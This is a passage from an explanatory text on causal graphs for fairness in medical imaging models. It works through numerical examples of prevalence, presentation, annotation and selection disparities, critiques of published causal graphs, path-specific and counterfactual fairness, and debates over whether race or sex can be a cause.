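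Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, define each disparity by the probability that differs between at least two groups, a and b:

- prevalence disparity: P(Z | a) ≠ P(Z | b)
- presentation disparity: P(X_Z | Z, a) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, b)
- annotation disparity: P(Y | Z, a) ≠ P(Y | Z, b)

All three probabilities enter the score of a perfectly fitted model that can tell the groups apart. By Bayes' rule, a patient in group a with disease features x_Z has

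odds of disease = [P(x_Z | Z = 1, a) / P(x_Z | Z = 0, a)] × [P(Z = 1 | a) / P(Z = 0 | a)].

If these odds correspond to a probability r, the model's score is

r × P(Y = 1 | Z = 1, a) + (1 − r) × P(Y = 1 | Z = 0, a).

In an invented example, group 1 has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. A sign appears on the scans of 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and every label is correct. Of the 240 patients with the sign, 160 are ill, so a perfect model gives each of them a score of 67%. In each version of the example, group 2 differs from group 1 in one respect.

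| How group 2 differs | Score with the sign | Score without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 67% | 5.3% |
| Prevalence: 11.1% are ill, not 20% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Presentation: 40% of the ill have the sign, not 80% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Annotation: doctors label a quarter of the ill as healthy | 50% | 3.9% |

Each disparity lowers the score from 67% to 50% for a group 2 patient who has the sign. The score for a group 2 patient without the sign differs between disparities, but only because the example holds everything else fixed. If several things could differ at once, different causes could again produce identical data, as the scars and the missed diagnoses did.

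These scores also depend on the model being able to infer the patient's group from the image. Jones and Glocker use the term "subgroup separability" for how easily the group can be predicted from the image, which reflects the strength of the arrow A → X_A. They measured it by training classifiers to predict sex, age band, race or skin type from medical images. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in a set of retinal images to 0.99 for sex in a set of chest X-rays, and was above 0.9 for every attribute they tested in chest X-rays. If the images contained no information about the group, a perfect model would have to average the two groups, and with the annotation disparity in the table it would give every patient with the sign a score of 58%.

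### Prevalence disparities

For each disparity, Jones and colleagues describe one example they consider fair and one they consider unfair. In the first prevalence example, a model predicts patients' outcomes from brain MRI scans, and age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. A perfect model would detect signs of age in the scan and give older patients higher scores for the same signs of disease. In the second, a model predicts biopsy results from skin photographs, and race affects who has access to a dermatology clinic. Patients without access never enter the dataset, so race and disease can be associated among the patients in it even if they are unrelated in the population. A perfect model would use pigmentation to reproduce that association. According to Jones and colleagues, observational data alone is not enough to distinguish the causal structures within any of their three pairs of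 examples.

Differences in recorded disease rates in real datasets have the same ambiguity. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) was labelled in 18.3% of Black patients, 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients. These differences could reflect how common the condition is, which patients had X-rays, how the labels were made, or a mixture of these.

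Prevalence does not matter if X_Z reveals the condition with certainty. If every ill patient had the sign and no healthy patient did, a perfect model would score everyone with the sign at 100% and everyone else at 0%, however common the disease was in each group. The no-bias criterion would then hold despite the arrow A → Z. This is consistent with d-separation, which guarantees independence when every path is blocked but does not guarantee an association when one is open. A badly displaced fracture on an X-ray probably comes close to this case, whereas early dementia on a brain scan does not. An annotation disparity still has an effect even when the condition is certain, because the group affects which label an ill patient receives.

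### Presentation disparities

In Jones and colleagues' fair example of a presentation disparity, the breast tissue of men and women differs in density, which can make the same cancer look different. In their unfair example, hospitals in different places have different policies on when to refer patients for ultrasound, so patients in one place are scanned at a later stage of the disease. A perfect model would learn to recognise each place from the marks its scanners leave on the images, and would then interpret the same disease features differently depending on the place. If all the hospitals adopted one referral policy, what the model had learned about each place would no longer apply.

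An analyst can make the ultrasound graph clearer by adding disease stage as a variable, which replaces the arrow A → X_Z with A → stage → X_Z. Someone would have to measure the stage to check the explanation. Castro and colleagues recommend including only enough detail to cover every relevant pathway.

Some features depend on both the disease and the group, so they don't fit neatly into X_Z or X_A. For example, inflammation reddens the skin, but the redness is harder to see on darker skin. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning* includes a graph with an interaction feature of this kind. The feature is a collider between A and Z, so A and Z become associated in a model that uses it, even if the disease is equally common in every group.

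The experiments in that paper show how easily such a feature can arise by accident. To imitate a presentation disparity, Jones and colleagues blurred the images of half the ill patients in one group and no others. Because the added blur appeared only in ill patients, a model could learn to treat it as a sign of disease, which is a different problem from the disease being harder to see.

### Annotation disparities

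When doctors diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan, they may consider the patient's age, because osteoporosis and the diseases that resemble it become more or less common with age. Two patients with the same disease features can then receive different diagnoses. A perfect model would learn the doctors' rule from age-related features such as bone density.

In the unfair example in Jones and colleagues, a language model labels chest X-rays from the radiologists' reports. A model trained mostly on English may mislabel more of the Spanish reports. The patient's location affects both the language of the report and the marks the scanner leaves on the image. An image classifier trained on these labels can use the marks to predict which labels are wrong, and then repeat the mistakes for new patients from the same place.

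Automated labels have caused a similar problem in practice. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that the automated labels in MAMA-MIA, a breast MRI dataset, had an age-related bias. Testing a model against these labels misrepresented the model's own bias, and training on them amplified it. Younger patients' cases were also harder to learn in themselves, and balancing the training data by difficulty did not remove the performance gap between age groups. A graph for this dataset may therefore need an arrow from age to the image features as well as one from age to the label.

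In both examples from Jones and colleagues, someone reads the image before the label exists, so the arrow runs from the image to the label, X_Z → Y. This changes which disparities violate the criterion. If the disease is more common in one group, the path X_A ← A → Z → X_Z → Y now passes through X_Z as part of a chain, so conditioning on X_Z blocks it. A difference in presentation creates the path X_A ← A → X_Z → Y, which conditioning on X_Z also blocks. Only a direct influence of the group on the label still violates the criterion. However, the model is now learning to imitate the annotators, so if they all overlook the same kind of tumour, a perfect model will too.

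### Who gets scanned

The decision to scan a patient can create a prevalence disparity where the population has none. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill people and 900 healthy people. Doctors scan everyone who is ill, but only half of the healthy people in group 1 and a fifth of those in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people scanned | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Healthy people scanned | 450 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
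| Prevalence in the population | 10% | 10% |
| Prevalence in the dataset | 100/550 = 18.2% | 100/280 = 35.7% |

The group with fewer scans appears to have more disease. In the graph, group (A) and condition (Z) both affect selection (S), so S is a collider. Everyone in the dataset has S = 1, which opens the path X_A ← A → S ← Z → Y. To cover such cases, Jones and colleagues include selection in the no-bias criterion, Y ⊥ X_A | {X_Z, S}.

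Suppose a feature is eight times as common in ill people as in healthy people. A perfect model trained on this dataset would give patients with the feature a score of 64% in group 1 and 82% in group 2. In the whole population, people with the feature would have a 47% risk in both groups. The model's scores are correct for patients whom doctors select in the same way as before, but they would be too high if a clinic began to scan everyone.

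In Favier and colleagues' formula for biased selection, the constant δ gives the size of the distortion. It is the share of ill people who are scanned divided by the share of healthy people who are scanned, which is 2 in group 1 and 5 in group 2. If doctors scanned half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 regardless of illness, δ would be 1 for both groups. The dataset would contain 500 scans from group 1 and 200 from group 2, with 10% prevalence in each. Group 2 would contribute only 20 ill patients, which might be too few to learn from, but that is a source of algorithmic bias and does not violate the no-bias criterion. Similarly, unequal access to dermatology distorts prevalence only if illness also affects who reaches the clinic, for example if people with poor access go only when a lesion looks alarming.

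Scan rates differ between groups. *The influence of patient race on the use of diagnostic imaging* (Ross, Kalia and colleagues, 2020) analysed a national survey of US emergency departments from 2006 to 2016. Doctors ordered imaging at 49.3% of visits by white patients and 41.4% of those by minority patients. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and features of the hospital, the odds of imaging were still 16% lower for minority patients. *Analysis of Racial and Ethnic Diversity of Population Served and Imaging Used* found that US children's hospitals used imaging at 34.2% of emergency visits by white children, 26.1% of those by Hispanic children and 24.6% of those by Black children.

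These figures support an arrow from race to selection, but they don't show how much selection distorts prevalence, which depends on how often ill people and healthy people are each scanned. Ross and colleagues did not adjust for the complaint that brought patients to hospital, and nobody knows which of the unscanned patients were ill.

Studies that report scan results add information, although they also leave out unscanned patients. The *Correction* to RESPECT-ED, a study of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, gives results for 7,062 scans from emergency departments. Women had 54.8% of the scans, and 12.1% of their scans showed a clot, compared with 17.6% of men's. Doctors may have scanned women on weaker suspicion, or clots may have been less common among women than among men with the same symptoms. Either explanation could produce these percentages, but each needs a different graph.

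Selection based on the image does less damage. Castro and colleagues observe that doctors send a skin lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy results leaves out most harmless-looking lesions. The arrow here is X_Z → S. Even if doctors refer one group more readily, the path X_A ← A → S ← X_Z ← Z → Y passes through X_Z, and conditioning on X_Z blocks it, so selection does not change the chance of cancer among lesions that look alike. The model will still be trained on few harmless-looking lesions, and the argument fails if doctors also consider symptoms that the photograph does not show, such as itching. The argument also can't apply to the decision to take a scan, because at that point there is no image.

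### CIPHER's four pathways

Other researchers have drawn different graphs of how patient groups differ, including the six that Pfohl and colleagues analysed. For example, *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph to decide what kinds of synthetic images to add to a training set. The graph has four routes from the sensitive attribute to the image, and a single variable, written here as Z, for both the disease and its label. The other symbols have also been changed to match those above.

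| CIPHER's name | Route | Example from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Population bias | A → X | Bones or overall brightness differ between groups, with or without disease |
| Manifestation bias | A → Z → X | A collapsed lung looks different in a smaller chest |
| Prevalence bias | A → S → X | A group is sampled less often or has a different natural rate of disease |
| Environment bias | A → Z → S → X | Older patients more often have fluid in the lungs, which affects who enters the data |

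CIPHER's "prevalence bias" combines two different things. If doctors scan fewer people from one group regardless of illness, the graph needs an arrow from A to S, and the recorded prevalence does not change. If the disease is naturally more common in one group, the graph needs an arrow from A to Z, and the difference in prevalence would remain even if doctors scanned everyone. In the scan-rate example, adding more patients from group 2 by the same selection process would ease a shortage of images but leave the prevalence at 35.7%. An analyst who finds "prevalence bias" therefore doesn't yet know whether the dataset is too small, misleading or accurate. Jia and colleagues illustrate the category with 56.7% for White patients and under 11% for Asian patients. These are probably each group's share of the dataset, since differences in disease rates are unlikely to be so large.

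"Manifestation bias" has a related problem. Jia and colleagues define it as a difference in how the same disease looks in different groups, but the route A → Z → X cannot produce one. Among patients with the same disease, Z is fixed, so the group cannot affect the image through it. Representing the smaller chest requires an arrow directly from the group (A) to the image (X). The arrow A → Z represents how common the disease is in each group, so natural differences in disease rates belong on this route instead.

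The graph also has an arrow from selection to the image, which limits its use for fairness analysis. Adding a scan to a dataset does not change the scan's pixels. Jia and colleagues define the image as the one finally observed, so the arrow may be meant to show that selection determines which images the developer sees. But a dataset contains only selected scans, so selection cannot carry an effect from one variable to another within it. Selection can create an association between group and disease, because both affect which scans are selected.

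The graph also cannot represent annotation disparities, because it treats the label and the disease as the same thing. Jia and colleagues claim that their method blocks every path by which the sensitive attribute can bias the data, which can be true only if the labels are equally accurate in every group. Their synthetic images narrowed the gaps between groups in tests, but this does not show that the graph is correct.

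### Mistakes that spoil a graph

Selection is the easiest part of the graph to leave out, because a dataset contains no record of the people who never entered it. An analyst who drew the lung-clot data without S would have to explain the difference between women and men in some other way, probably with an arrow from sex to disease. The graph would then show a biological cause for a difference that doctors' decisions may have produced. Castro and colleagues add that developers can introduce selection themselves, for instance by balancing the numbers of ill and healthy patients in the training data.

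CIPHER treats the label as the condition itself, which is another common mistake, and agreement between annotators does not justify it. *From Detection to Mitigation* found that disagreement over labels was generally low and similar across groups, apart from a larger difference by age, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major source of bias. But disagreement can reveal random errors, not errors that annotators share. If every radiologist tends to miss the same condition in women, their labels will agree even when they are wrong.

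Leaving the hospital or its scanner out of the graph can make a difference between hospitals look like an effect of the patient's group. Suppose that one hospital correctly labels 90% of its ill patients and another only 60%, regardless of group. If 80% of the ill patients in group 1 attend the first hospital but only 20% of those in group 2 do, the labels are correct for 84% of ill patients in group 1 and 66% in group 2. An analyst who omitted the hospital would draw an arrow from group to label and might conclude that doctors treat the groups differently. Adding the hospital as an environment variable E, with arrows to the label and to the group, shows that the disparity comes from where patients go.

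The view from which an X-ray is taken can matter as much as the scanner. Radiographers usually take a chest X-ray from back to front while the patient stands, but they may take it from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. The front-to-back view makes the heart look larger. If older patients are also less able to stand, age and illness both affect the view, and the view affects the image. Researchers often keep only one view to avoid this difference in appearance, as Jia and colleagues did with back-to-front X-rays. However, this also selects patients who could stand. The view is then a collider between age and illness, so this selection can change how the two are associated.

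Reversed arrows in the graph can lead to wrong predictions about the effect of a change. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways of generating altered medical images. The first changes a chosen variable and holds the others fixed. The second also updates every variable statistically associated with the chosen one. The third, a causal method, changes the chosen variable and updates only the variables that the chosen one affects.

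Suppose a developer wants to see how a healthy 50-year-old's brain scan would look with Alzheimer's disease. A method based on associations would probably make the brain look older as well, because Alzheimer's patients tend to be older. A causal method with an arrow from age to disease (A → Z) would keep the patient's age at 50. If the arrow were reversed, the method would change the age too, and the scan would mix the effects of disease with those of ageing.

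Ibrahim and colleagues tested each method on coloured images of handwritten digits they had generated from four known graphs. This let them compare the results with the true causal process, which is impossible with real medical data. Observations of age (A) and disease (Z) alone would not reveal a reversed arrow, because P(A) · P(Z | A) and P(Z) · P(A | Z) describe the same joint distribution. To choose the arrow's direction, the analyst has to know that ageing raises the risk of dementia and that dementia does not change a person's age.

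## Deciding which causal pathways are legitimate

A correct causal graph does not settle which of its pathways a model may use. In the Berkeley admissions case, one pathway from gender to admission runs through department choice, because women applied more often to competitive departments. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, accept this pathway if applicants controlled their own choice, arguing that free will then overrides the cultural conditions behind it. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute women's choices in their version of the case to "various societal pressures". If the university ignored gender, both accounts have the same causal graph and fit the same admissions data. They differ on how far a choice made under social pressure is the applicant's own, and more admissions data would not resolve that disagreement.

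Calling a causal pathway fair is a claim about how institutions ought to treat people, so it needs a moral premise from outside the graph, whose arrows describe only cause and effect. Law supplies some of these premises. In the US, a rule that doesn't mention race or sex but disadvantages one group can still be lawful if it serves a "business necessity". *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) builds a fairness criterion on this idea. Someone must list the pathways that business necessity covers before the criterion can be applied, and it then requires the effect along every other pathway to be zero.

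### Three questions about a pathway

For medical imaging, Jones and colleagues offer a checklist of three questions about each disparity: whether it will persist in deployment, whether a known biological mechanism causes it, and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use the sensitive information. In easy cases the three answers agree. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease through biology and does so in every clinic, and few ethicists would object to a model that took age into account. For labelling errors in Spanish-language reports, the answer to all three questions is no.

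The first question has two versions. In the checklist, it is about the actual deployment, whereas the no fair lunch argument relies on a thought experiment about an *unbiased* clinic, which Jones and colleagues admit is simplistic. The two versions have the same answer if the bias is about to end, for example because a hospital has dropped an old labelling policy, but their answers can differ if the bias will continue.

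Suppose that clinics in one district are underfunded, so patients there wait months longer for a scan than patients in a better-funded district. Among patients whose scans show the same faint shadow, cancer has spread in 20% of those from the underfunded district and 10% of those from the other. A new model will serve the same two districts, and nobody expects the funding to change. The checklist favours treating the pathway as fair because the disparity will persist in deployment, but the pathway is unfair under the thought experiment because the disparity would disappear in an unbiased clinic.

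Suppose also that doctors order further tests when the risk of spread is above 15%. A model that can distinguish the districts' scanners gives the patients who waited a score of 20% and the others 10%, so those who waited get the tests. Removing the effect of the unjust delays from the score harms the patients who waited. A model designed for a world without delays gives everyone 10%, so nobody gets the tests and doctors miss the spread in one in five of those patients.

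The verdict may change if the hospital uses the score differently. If it gives scarce surgical places to the patients with the lowest risk of spread, people from the underfunded district lose out because they had to wait. Many would call that unfair, although the graph, the scores and the patients have not changed. An accurate score might still spare some of these patients an operation that cannot help them, so perhaps the real objection is to the rationing rule. Either way, anyone judging a pathway has to specify which decision the score will inform.

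Neither use of the score shortens the wait. *Clinical Algorithms, Racism, and "Fairness" in Healthcare* (El-Azab and Nong, 2023) argues that work on fair clinical algorithms generally neglects how racism shapes health outcomes and does little to repair the harm. A model can direct tests towards the patients who waited, but the disparity will last as long as the clinics lack money.

### Biology that reflects deprivation

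A biological difference between groups can begin with deprivation, so the question about biology is less factual than it looks. Suppose a model measures lung volume on CT scans and flags patients below 80% of the healthy average. People without lung disease average 5.0 litres in group 1 and 4.5 litres in group 2. If the model uses a separate average for each group, the cut-offs are 4.0 and 3.6 litres, so it flags a patient with 3.8 litres if they are in group 1 but not if they are in group 2.

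The lower cut-off prevents false alarms if the half-litre difference comes from inherited body proportions. But if the difference comes from childhood air pollution, the lower cut-off treats damage as normal, and some people who need investigation won't get it. Both explanations involve a biological mechanism, so the second question doesn't distinguish between them. An analyst could replace the arrow from group to lung volume with the chain group → pollution → lung volume. This would make the moral problem easier to see, but someone would still have to decide whether the pathway is legitimate.

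Whether a causal pathway is legitimate also depends on the model's intended use. A model that estimates the risk of lung disease should take pollution damage into account, because patients with that damage are at higher risk, but a model that defines a healthy lung should not treat the damage as normal.

A causal pathway can be fair even if its mechanism is unknown. Doctors may establish that a disease is more common in one group long before anyone can explain why.

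### Deciding with clinicians and ethicists

The third question rightly refers the matter to an ethicist, but two ethicists could disagree about the lung standard, and the question gives them no procedure for deciding. McCradden and colleagues (2023) propose one in *What's fair is... fair?* Their framework, JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness and Anti-Bias), draws on medical ethics, research ethics, feminist philosophy of science and theories of justice. McCradden also co-wrote "No Fair Lunch", which cites the framework to support its claim that a medical ethicist's judgement is needed and depends on the application.

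JustEFAB covers a model's whole life cycle in the hospital. During design, the team openly decides how to settle conflicts between ethical values. The hospital then runs a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but clinicians do not see the scores. After that, the hospital evaluates the model prospectively while clinicians use it.

For the lung-volume model, the design stage would be the time to ask lung specialists what causes the half-litre difference, and to ask ethicists and patients which people would lose care under a lower cut-off. The silent trial could count the patients in group 2 with volumes between 3.6 and 4.0 litres, and follow-up tests could show how many of them have lung disease. If many do, the case for the lower cut-off is weak. This evidence can change people's minds about the facts, but it will not settle disagreements about how many false alarms are worth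 one earlier diagnosis, and the outcome of those depends on who sits on the committee.

### Dividing a seven-point gap

Once people have judged the pathways, an analyst can calculate how much of a gap each one carries. Suppose that a model estimates the risk of a heart condition from chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 100. It picks up the patient's age from the image, and also whether the scan came from a portable machine:

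score = 0.5 × age + 10 × portable,

where "portable" is 1 for a portable scan and 0 otherwise. Women in the dataset are on average eight years older than men, because the condition develops later in women. They also have more portable scans, because the ward that admits most of them is far from the X-ray room.

| | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 60 | 68 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 points |
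| Portable scans | 20% | 50% | 0.3 × 10 = 3 points |
| Average score | 32 | 39 | 7 points |

If clinicians accept the later onset as a biological difference but reject the ward's location as a reason for a higher score, 4 points of the gap are legitimate and 3 are not. A rule that requires equal average scores would remove all 7 points.

Plečko and Bareinboim divide a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the group A changes but the intermediate variables W, which the group influences, stay as they were. They write it as P(y with A = a₁ and W as under a₀) − P(y with A = a₀). The direct effect here is zero because the formula for the score does not include sex. If the model also added 2 points for being a woman, the direct effect would be 2 and the gap would be 9.

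The indirect effect passes through the intermediate variables. A spurious effect comes from a common cause of group and outcome, or from some other association that the group did not produce. If the table compared two racial groups, the age difference would probably produce a spurious effect. Race doesn't make anyone older, but past migration could give two populations different ages. The gap would then consist of 4 spurious points and 3 indirect ones. "Spurious" describes only the route by which a difference arises, so clinicians might accept those 4 points as readily as they did for women.

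In the comparison of women and men, both routes are indirect, so the three-way split cannot separate the part clinicians accept from the part they reject. Separating them requires a path-specific effect, which Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) define in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* as the change in the outcome when the group changes along chosen paths and keeps its baseline value along all others. Changing sex only along the scanner path gives an effect of 3 points.

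Binkyte and colleagues relate such calculations to a question courts ask in discrimination cases, namely whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's sex or race. They also propose asking what would have happened without the algorithm, by comparing the attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its effect on the algorithm's predictions. If doctors' own risk estimates differed by 5 points between comparable groups of women and men, the model would have added 2 points. This comparison shows whether the model has made a disparity worse, but a model could pass it by reproducing an unfair disparity exactly.

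### When effects interact or cancel

The two parts of the gap add up to 7 because each year of age has the same effect for both scan types. Suppose instead that each year adds 0.5 points for ordinary scans and 1 point for portable ones, while a portable scan still adds 10 points at age 60. If age and scan type are unrelated within each sex, the average is still 32 for men but rises to 41 for women. This 9-point gap can be divided in several ways.

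| Method | Through age | Through scanner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change age first, then scanner | 4.8 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Change scanner first, then age | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Change each separately, starting from men | 4.8 | 3 | 7.8 |

The last method leaves out the 1.2 points that appear only when women's greater age and greater use of portable scans occur together. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) measures direct and indirect effects from a single baseline, so the two may not add up to the total for the same reason. Plečko and Bareinboim make them add up by starting the direct effect from one group and the indirect effect from the other, which is a convention for assigning the shared points. An auditor who reports that the scanner accounts for 3 points, or for 4.2, should say which convention produced the number.

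Two studies of intensive care separated direct from indirect effects. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) compared outcomes by race in Australia and the United States. Among patients with comparable age, chronic health, severity of illness and admission diagnosis, those from the minority group were more likely to survive. The indirect effect came through differences in chronic health, diagnosis and severity. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) compared survival by Indigenous status and found almost no overall difference, because substantial effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

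The survival advantage among comparable patients is hard to interpret. A "direct" effect includes every route that the analyst did not measure, and the 2025 study lists socioeconomic status, recorded only in the Australian data, as a possible hidden influence. All the patients had been admitted to intensive care, so differences in who gets admitted could also contribute to the advantage. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal terms without rigorous evidence, which is more likely when a decomposition looks precise.

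Effects can cancel even within a single pathway. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. If half of the applicants are young, the average direct effect of gender is zero, although gender affects every applicant's chances. Calculating the effect separately for each age group would reveal the discrimination.

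### Counterfactual fairness

Average effects describe groups. Kusner and colleagues instead ask whether a decision about one person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and group a, and for every other group a′,

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a)

for every possible value y. To compute such a counterfactual, the analyst has to infer the person's noise terms before changing the group.

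A 73-year-old woman with a portable scan scores 46.5 under the original formula. She is five years older than the average woman, so her counterfactual age as a man is 65. If each patient has a noise value between 0 and 1, a woman might get a portable scan when hers is below 0.5 and a man when his is below 0.2. Because this woman had a portable scan, her value is below 0.5, and the chance that it is also below 0.2 is 40%. Her counterfactual score is therefore 42.5 with probability 40% and 32.5 otherwise, an average of 36.5.

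Her score would fall by 10 points on average, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A woman with an ordinary scan would lose only the 4 points for age. The women are split evenly between the two types of scan, so the average loss is 7 points, as before.

These individual results depend on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. If a woman's chance of having a portable scan as a man did not depend on which type of scan she had as a woman, that chance would be 20%, and the 73-year-old's score would fall by 12 points instead of 10. The group averages would stay the same.

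One way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that the group does not affect, directly or indirectly. Leaving the group itself out of the model is not enough. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers (U) prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race (A) also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. If X = αA + βU is the preference for red cars and γU is the accident rate, a price based on X alone penalises that race. A linear model that uses both X and A learns

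Ŷ = (γ/β)(X − αA) = γU,

which is counterfactually fair. The model needs to know the driver's race in order to subtract its influence on the choice of car.

For diagnosis, the definition is often too strict. It treats the group's entire influence as unfair, so if age were the sensitive attribute, a dementia model could not use the extra risk that comes with age. It may also have much the same consequences as demographic parity, which a perfect diagnostic model violates whenever prevalence differs between groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this equivalence. Kusner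 and colleagues had derived demographic parity under narrower conditions, one of which is that the relevant noise terms can be calculated exactly from the group and the observed features. In the heart example, this is possible for age but not for scan type.

### Correcting only the unfair pathways

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) relaxes counterfactual fairness by counting a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair pathways only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every pathway is unfair.

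In the heart example, the 73-year-old woman now keeps her age, and only her scan type changes. Her average score becomes 40.5 instead of 46.5, while a woman of the same age with an ordinary scan keeps her average score of 36.5. The correction averages 3 points across all women, which leaves the 4-point gap that clinicians accepted.

Forbidding the model to use scan type would be simpler, but it would discard useful information about both men and women, because patients who are too ill to stand often have portable scans. Chiappa and Gillam raise this objection to two earlier methods. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over every variable that the group affects through an unfair pathway, so the prediction ignores the individual's own values for those variables. The method by Kilbertus and colleagues cancels such a variable's contribution altogether. Chiappa and Gillam instead subtract the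 part of the variable that the unfair arrow produced and keep the rest.

The correction has to follow the unfair influence through the later variables. Suppose that a portable machine also adds 4 units of blur to the image, and each unit raises the score by 0.5 points. The effect of sex through the scanner is then

0.3 × (10 + 4 × 0.5) = 3.6 points.

The blur from portable machines needs correcting because the ward's location leads to more of it in women's images, even though there is nothing unfair in itself about a portable machine blurring an image.

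The method needs the right equations, and a hidden common cause can make them impossible to estimate by ordinary regression. In this example, severe illness both makes a portable scan more likely and raises the risk of heart disease. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst cannot tell how many of the 10 points come from the machine. Chiappa and Gillam suggest methods that infer hidden variables, but these require further assumptions. A network that reads pixels also has no separate input for scan type, so a developer might have to generate an altered image for each patient.

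Path-specific methods are easier to apply when the pathway runs through a single known device. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies them to treatment decisions based on readings from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these calculations change a patient's race or sex while keeping something else the same, and it is not obvious what such a change means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the analyst must first choose which counterfactual worlds to compare and what makes one close to ours. A Black patient's white counterpart might live in the same neighbourhood, or in the neighbourhood where a white person with the same job would probably live. The second counterpart may have access to a better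 hospital, so the two comparisons can give different answers about the same scan.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* A causal graph puts sex in one node and its supposed effects in others, and assumes that each mechanism could change while the rest stayed intact. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, just as having three sides is part of what it is to be a triangle. If being a woman in a given society partly consists in facing certain expectations and treatment, an arrow from sex to social treatment wrongly represents part of that status as its effect. The effect of sex "with treatment held fixed" would then have no clear meaning.

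This objection is stronger for some arrows in imaging graphs than for others. Unequal access to clinics may well be part of what race is in a segregated society. Breast density is harder to describe as part of a social status, and an analyst who cares about density can put it in the graph in place of sex. But many disputes about fairness concern access and treatment, where the objection is most convincing.

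A related objection is that nobody can assign race or sex the way a trial assigns a drug. Plečko and Bareinboim agree that no one intends to, but reply that a structural model still gives the effect of race or sex a precise meaning and helps to separate the sources of a disparity. Their reply answers the practical objection but not that of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that the separate equations in such a model describe anything real.

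### Perceptions, remedies and markers

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, propose studying the effect of how a particular decision-maker perceives a person's group at a particular time. If group membership is instead treated as a cause that acts from conception, almost everything measured about the person later could be a consequence of it, and comparing people who share those measurements can hide discrimination. In their hypothetical example, interviewers unfairly give one gender lower scores, and a firm then hires strictly by score. Gender appears to have no effect on hiring among applicants with equal scores.

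Researchers can also change perceptions. A well-known experiment altered the names on job applications to measure racial discrimination. Similarly, a hospital could randomly change the recorded sex on copies of a scan request and compare the radiologists' reports, which would test for an arrow from group to label. Rahmattalabi and Xiang call a process fair in this sense if the average effect of the change is zero. The result applies only to the cue that was changed, since a name and a postcode may affect a reader differently.

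Starting the study when the radiologist opens the scan makes it easier to find comparable patients in the two groups, because their symptoms and referrals are already settled, but the study will miss any discrimination in the referral. The approach also suits annotation disparities much better than biological ones, because a radiologist's perception of a patient's age does not explain why dementia becomes more common with age.

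VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) offer another reply in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*. They suggest asking how much of a racial inequality would remain if another factor, such as socioeconomic status, had the same distribution in every group. The hypothetical change is to income or schooling, which policies can affect, not race. In the heart example, the 3 points through the scanner are the part of the gap that would disappear if the hospital gave women portable scans as often as men. This makes sense even to someone who denies that sex is a cause.

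The reinterpretation still requires causal assumptions, because the analyst must know how changing the scanners would affect the scores. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because the inequality that remains after equalising income is only the part that policy would not remove. Calling it "the effect of race" or "discrimination" needs a further argument. The weaker conclusion may be enough for a hospital that wants to reduce a disparity.

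A graph can also treat the group as a marker of unobserved causes instead of as a cause. If ancestry or neighbourhood (U) affects both a patient's recorded race and the risk of disease, the graph has A ← U → Z in place of A → Z. Plečko and Bareinboim's template allows such hidden common causes between the group and variables it does not influence. The analysis of dataset bias hardly changes, because the path X_A ← A ← U → Z → Y is open, as X_A ← A → Z → Y was.

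Fairness definitions that depend on the *effects* of the group change much more. If race has no effect on neighbourhood, a model can use neighbourhood freely and still be counterfactually fair, however large the resulting gap between races. An analyst could make a disparity acceptable by reversing or removing an arrow in the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They argue that if leaving a cause of the sensitive attribute unprotected leads to a counterintuitive result, the list of protected attributes is wrong and should normally include such causes. Under their rule, an analyst whose graph makes neighbourhood a cause of recorded race would have to protect neighbourhood too.

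## Checking the graph against data

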